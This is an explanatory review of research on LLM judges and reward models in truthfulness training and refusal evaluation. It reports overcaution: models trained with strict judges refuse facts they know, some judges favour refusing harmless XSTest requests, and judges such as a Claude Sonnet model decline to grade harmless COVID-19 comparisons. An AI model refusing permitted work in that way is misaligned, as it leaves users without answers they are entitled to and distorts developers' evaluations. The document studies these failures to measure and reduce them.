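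The main measure, truthfulness, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the same formula as the three-way reward, so a model trained on that reward has an advantage on it over one trained for accuracy. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, both models still scored slightly below zero after three-way training, with or without documents, which is worse than if they had refused every question.

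### What a trained model inherits from its judge

A three-way reward depends on knowing which answers are right. Without an answer key, developers can ask an LLM judge, but the judge's mistakes then become part of the reward. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of those mistakes affect a trained model's behavior on new questions.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was again the better choice only when the chance of acceptance was above 50%. Each of the 814 runs trained a model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. The main judges were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They saw the question and the answer but no reference answer, and returned a probability that the answer was correct.

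At the default threshold of 0.5, the judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Models trained with this judge learned to answer every question. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the judge, compared with 11 after training with an answer key. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter thresholds, at which a judge accepted 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers.

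When a judge accepted a wrong answer during training, the effect was mostly limited to that question. A judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions. The model had memorized individual answers that the judge accepted, and these were little help on other questions.

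The effect of unfair rejections spread much further when they were concentrated on one kind of question. Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia, and Llama answered twelve of them correctly. At its strictest threshold, the Qwen judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. That threshold was above 98%, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had named correctly before training, including ones that had never appeared in the training questions. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

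To check that the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections, changed only those twelve by hand and trained new models. The table shows how many of the former capitals each model had known but now refused to name.

| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four unfair rejections in 750 questions were enough to make Llama refuse most of the questions in the category. The knowledge was still in the model, since the Llama models trained with the Qwen judge correctly named 94% of the capitals they had refused to give when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

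Stronger graders avoided the problem. The next table gives results for Llama on PopQA, the question set that included the capitals. The reward is recalculated with the true answers, so 100 means every answer was right and 50 is the score for always refusing.

| Grader used in training | True reward on new questions | Known former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.7 | — |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
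| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reference | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, default threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |
| Llama's own majority answer | 82.9 | 11% |

The strictest Qwen judge left Llama worse off than no training. But excessive refusal doesn't always lower the overall score. When Yue and Vance set the Qwen judge to accept as many answers as the answer key did, Llama's true reward was about the same as at the default threshold, and it gave only a third as many wrong answers. It still refused 42% of the questions about former capitals that it knew the answers to. A developer would have to count refusals separately for each kind of question to notice this.

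A jury of five judges didn't help, because they all had the same doubt. The majority vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the models trained on the jury's verdicts lost 85% to 95% of the category.

A model can learn to refuse too often even when its answers are graded with an answer key. The key for the question set NQ-open accepted only certain wordings, and rejected 37–39% of the answers that a later check found to be right. These rejections affected all kinds of questions, and Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions. In four of six Qwen runs, the final model answered "I don't know" to everything.

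The method in the last row of the table uses no judge and no answer key. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 answers agreed, they rewarded that answer, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of model and question set, this method did about as well on average as rewarding with the answer key. It did worse for Qwen on TriviaQA, where the model often repeated the same wrong answer, so developers would still need some labeled questions to choose the cut-off.

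Yue and Vance also tried leaving the judges lenient and raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.5 to 0.85. They had to stop dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that step can cancel out the size of the reward. In a group with only refusals and wrong answers, for example, dividing gives the same advantages whether a refusal earns 0.5 or 0.85. The higher reward avoided most of the damage to the former capitals, but the Qwen model trained with the lenient Qwen judge still gave twice as many wrong answers as one trained with the answer key.

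A judge's preference for a style of answer spreads to new questions more easily than its mistakes about individual facts do. When a grader rewarded long answers, the trained models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A preference for exact figures or citations might spread the same way, since a model can add them to an answer on any subject, but the experiments didn't test this.

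They also provide little evidence about what happens when a judge undervalues refusals. In the main experiments, "I don't know" always earned a fixed reward, so the judge could be wrong only about substantive answers. Yue and Vance began work on a task with 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful open-ended requests, where the models could refuse. Two judges scored the untrained models' responses, but their rejections of harmless answers weren't concentrated in particular categories. The task therefore couldn't show whether concentrated rejections would spread, and Yue and Vance trained no models on it.

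## Refusals of harmful or impossible requests: judges against human voters

LLM judges seem to rate refusals on ethical grounds higher than people do, which suggests that they don't have a general bias against refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared users' votes with verdicts by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on the same pairs of responses. Both judges rated ethical refusals much higher than users did.

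### Nearly 50,000 votes

The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a request, sees responses from two models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch kept the 49,938 comparisons in which the user had sent only one message. This excluded longer conversations, where a user might have been trying to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards.

A small language model, which Pasch had trained on 3,500 hand-labeled Arena responses, then sorted the responses into five classes. It was right 88% of the time. An ethical refusal declines because the request is harmful, illegal or inappropriate, and a technical refusal declines because the model lacks some ability or information, such as access to current news. Ethical and technical disclaimers raise the same concerns but still answer at least part of the request. All other responses count as normal. The 88% accuracy figure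 doesn't show how often the classifier confused ethical refusals with technical ones.

GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged each pair with Zheng and colleagues' prompt, which doesn't list safety among its criteria. In the table, the first figure is the share of all comparisons that the response won, and the figure in parentheses leaves out ties.

| Response | Number | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
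| Normal | 87,054 | 36% (52%) | 46% (51%) | 50% (52%) |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% (53%) | 46% (50%) | 49% (50%) |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% (43%) | 43% (47%) | 44% (45%) |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% (14%) | 31% (38%) | 27% (32%) |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% (26%) | 27% (31%) | 24% (27%) |

Neither judge favored refusals. When GPT-4o picked a winner, it chose the other response over an ethical refusal 62% of the time, compared with 86% for users. The gap between judges and users was much smaller for technical refusals.

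The gap in win rates overstates how differently GPT-4o and users judged ethical refusals, because users declared more ties (41% of these comparisons, compared with 19% for GPT-4o). Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with users, but they lost about equally often (50% with GPT-4o and 51% with users). Both models probably refused in some of the tied pairs, and choosing one refusal over another doesn't show that a judge prefers refusing to answering.

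Pasch partly addresses this with a regression that controls for both responses' length and similarity to the request, and for whether the competing response refused. The table shows how much a refusal changed the chance of winning, in percentage points, compared with a normal response.

| Who judged | Ethical refusal | Technical refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Users | −32.2 | −20.0 |
| GPT-4o | −11.5 | −19.8 |
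| Llama 3 70B | −23.2 | −29.4 |

Users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalized technical refusals more. GPT-4o's penalty for technical refusals was almost the same as the users', while Llama's was larger. A more direct test would use only the pairs with one refusal and one normal response.

Position bias can't explain the result. Pasch doesn't mention running each pair in both orders, so GPT-4o may sometimes have chosen by position, which would push every win rate toward 50%. But GPT-4o would have had to do this about two thirds of the time to raise the win rate of ethical refusals from 14% to 38%. That would also have raised the rate for technical refusals from 26% to about 42%, not the 31% observed.

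### Overrated by judges or underrated by users

Pasch calls the result "moderation bias" and suggests that it comes from the judges' own safety training. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a model acting as a judge may treat an ethical refusal as a sign of good behavior. If developers use the judge's verdicts to train other models, those models could learn to refuse more often than users want.

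The users could also be the ones who are wrong. In the Arena, the voter is the person who made the request, and someone who wanted help with a scam is not well placed to decide whether the model should have helped. Pasch doesn't take a side but notes that refusals can protect minors and other vulnerable people even when users find them annoying.

Arena votes can't show whether judges overvalue refusals, users undervalue them, or both, because a vote records which response the user liked, not whether the request deserved a refusal. To find out, researchers would need people who hadn't written the requests to label each one as harmful or harmless without seeing the votes. Judges that overvalue refusals would choose them too often on the harmless requests, while users who undervalue refusals would often vote for the harmful answer on the others.

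Those labels still wouldn't explain why judges treat ethical and technical refusals differently, since they usually answer different requests. A user who asks for today's news may get a technical refusal from one model and useful background from another, and a judge could reasonably prefer the background. Researchers could separate the effect of the reason from that of the request by showing judges the same refusal twice, once with an ethical reason and once with a technical one.

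### Pairs with a known right verdict

Some test sets for reward models have the labels that the Arena lacks. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) includes 740 safety pairs, each with one refusal and one answer. The refusal is right in 490 pairs. The other 250 contain harmless requests with alarming words, taken from XSTest, a test of excessive refusal. *RM-Bench* (2024), which also draws on XSTest, gives the examples of asking how to make a bomb and how to kill an enemy in a video game.

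Chance is 50% on every set in this table:

| Model | Dangerous requests: refusal is right | XSTest, harmful: refusal is right | XSTest, harmless: answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 100.0% | 87.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 93.0% | 91.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 66.2% | 94.8% |
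| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 25.0% | 51.3% | 92.4% |

ArmoRM and Starling distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. Qwen favors refusals so strongly that it does worse than chance on the harmless requests, while UltraRM prefers the answer to a dangerous request 82% of the time. So even these models, from 2024 and earlier, did not share a bias against refusals.

Three of the six (StableLM, Qwen and Zephyr) are chat models rather than ordinary reward models. Lambert and colleagues calculated their preferences from how much training had raised the probability of each response:

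score = β × log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

Here β is a constant, and the response with the higher score wins. A chat model that has learned to refuse too much will therefore tend to prefer refusals when it acts as a judge.

An overall safety score can hide a judge's leaning toward refusals. Two thirds of the pairs call for a refusal, so a judge that always chose the refusal would get 66% of them right. StableLM scored 82.6% on safety overall but was barely better than chance on the harmless requests. Later studies don't always report harmful and harmless requests separately. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of written guidance for judges, gives one safety score per judge for this test set in its detailed results table.

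The preference data seem to influence whether a model favors refusals. Two versions of another Zephyr model, which differed only in how the developers filtered the data, scored 74.3% and 61.0% on safety. Lambert and colleagues attribute the difference to the removal of refusals from the data.

### The harder version has no harmless requests

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced these pairs with 450 new safety items. Each has one correct response, a refusal, and three incorrect ones that comply, so a judge choosing at random would score 25%. A judge must prefer the refusal to all three to get an item right. If its errors were independent, a judge that scores 90% would prefer the refusal to any one of the three about 96.5% of the time.

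The table includes factuality scores for comparison. For these scores, the judge has to pick an accurate answer over three with factual errors, many of them subtle.

| Model | Type | Safety | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Reward model | 96.9% | 76.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 96.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted | 90.9% | 67.4% |
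| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 90.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | 89.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 88.1% | 75.5% |

Malik and colleagues tried two grading formats for the prompted judges and reported the better result. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may score differently. Still, all 21 leading models they list scored at least 88.1% on safety.

The Skywork model in the top row picked the refusal of a harmful request almost every time, which is the clearest evidence that judges have no general bias against refusals. But in Coman and colleagues' test, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-v0.2 usually preferred an invented answer when the supplied text lacked the real one. A reward model can evidently learn to prefer refusals of harmful requests without learning to prefer them when evidence is missing.

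The new set has no harmless requests, so high safety scores on it don't show that these judges recognize when a refusal is wrong. The 2024 version is a better test of this.

The right verdict is also debatable in some cases. One request is for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the response counted as correct is a refusal that mentions infection and scarring. A reasonable person could prefer an answer with good advice on hygiene, even though Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand and tried to be cautious where users might disagree about what a model should do.

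A judge can also get good scores if it is told whether a request is harmful. Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate grading instructions for the harmful and harmless requests in a multilingual version of the 2024 XSTest test set. For harmful requests, they told the judge that the model must refuse and that any compliance should be penalized. For harmless ones, they told it that the model must respond and that unnecessary refusals should be penalized. These scores can show whether a judge applies a policy correctly, but not whether it can decide which requests are harmful.

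### Evidence on the judges' own training

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and the results provide some evidence on Pasch's explanation. They trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same combined preference data. The reward model built from the base version, which had no instruction or safety training, scored 82.7% on safety. Those built from four further-trained versions scored 86.0% to 89.8%.

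This fits the idea that a judge gets a preference for ethical refusals from its earlier training. But that training covered much more than safety, and the further-trained versions also did better on most other subjects. The base version also scored far above chance, so it must have learned a lot about refusals from the preference data alone.

Malik and colleagues compared two collections of preference data, Tulu and Skywork, on five starting models. The best reward models trained on Skywork scored 5 to 9 points higher on safety than the best trained on Tulu, but 8 to 13 points lower on factuality. Training a judge to prefer refusals of harmful requests may therefore do little to help it reject invented facts. But the two collections differ in many other ways, so the refusals in them may not explain these results.

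### What a single refusal label hides

Pasch's division of refusals into ethical and technical leaves out a common kind, the refusal that gives no reason, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." When Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, 77% of the responses were refusals. Of these, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited the provider's policy and 1% claimed the model lacked the ability. The reasons varied by model, with 92% of GPT-4o's refusals giving none and 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's giving an ethical one.

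A classifier that must label a bare refusal "ethical" or "technical" can only guess from its wording. If it labeled most bare refusals "ethical", Pasch's results for that class partly reflect how people and judges react to very short replies. The regression controls for length, but the lack of an explanation may also annoy users.

Refusals also differ in what else they contain. In Li and colleagues' results, 39% of refusals, on average, also offered something safer, such as general information or other resources. For example, a model asked how to get into a neighbor's email might decline but explain how to protect one's own account. A judge might prefer that response for its advice and give a bare refusal of the same request a low score. A researcher who gave both responses the same label would wrongly conclude that the judge was inconsistent about refusals.

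A refusal can be right and still be badly written. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm expressed moral disapproval of the request, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. A test that records only whether the model refused would score these the same as supportive refusals.

Refusals have also become less apologetic. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0–4% of those from models released by early 2026. Pasch's Arena votes predate these newer refusals, which users might react to differently.

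More detailed labels would help, but LLM judges don't assign all of them equally well. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels on what a response did in 95 of 100 cases and on the reason for refusing in 72 of 77. It agreed with them 83% of the time on whether a refusal provided a safer alternative. Claude Opus 4.8 found only 6 of the 20 refusals that people had labeled as suggesting a morally better course of action.

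### Judges that decline to grade

Judges sometimes refuse to grade a response. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 declined to classify 0.5% of the responses. Pasch's regressions include, without explanation, 38 fewer comparisons for GPT-4o than for the users. Gaps this small hardly affect an average, but some judges decline much more often.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, asked 25 judges which of two passages about COVID-19 better answered a query. One Claude Sonnet model declined 24.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and the other 23 never declined. The task was harmless, so the two judges that declined were presumably reacting to the medical subject.

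How researchers count the missing verdicts can change the result:

- If a program treats a refusal as unreadable output, the judge appears to have a formatting problem.
- If "refused" counts as a verdict of its own, a judge that declined every item would look perfectly consistent.
- If the program drops the refused items, the average covers only the items the judge was willing to grade, which are probably the less sensitive ones.

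Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate separately and comparing judges on the items that all of them graded. They also count cases where a judge graded an item under one wording of the instructions but declined to grade it under another.

When a judge refuses to grade some answers, a small test can lose much of its data. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used a Claude judge to score Brazilian Portuguese models from 1 to 10. The judge refused to score two of the six safety items, whatever the model had answered. The system returned these refusals as normal responses rather than errors, so the averages covered four items instead of six without warning. Menezes and colleagues found the same problem in all eight of the project's earlier reports that used this test.

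Their own model averaged 9.00 on the remaining four items, and a competitor averaged 9.75. Each of the two missing scores could be from 1 to 10, so the average over all six items could be from 6.3 to 9.3 for the first model and from 6.8 to 9.8 for the second, and either model could have had the higher average.
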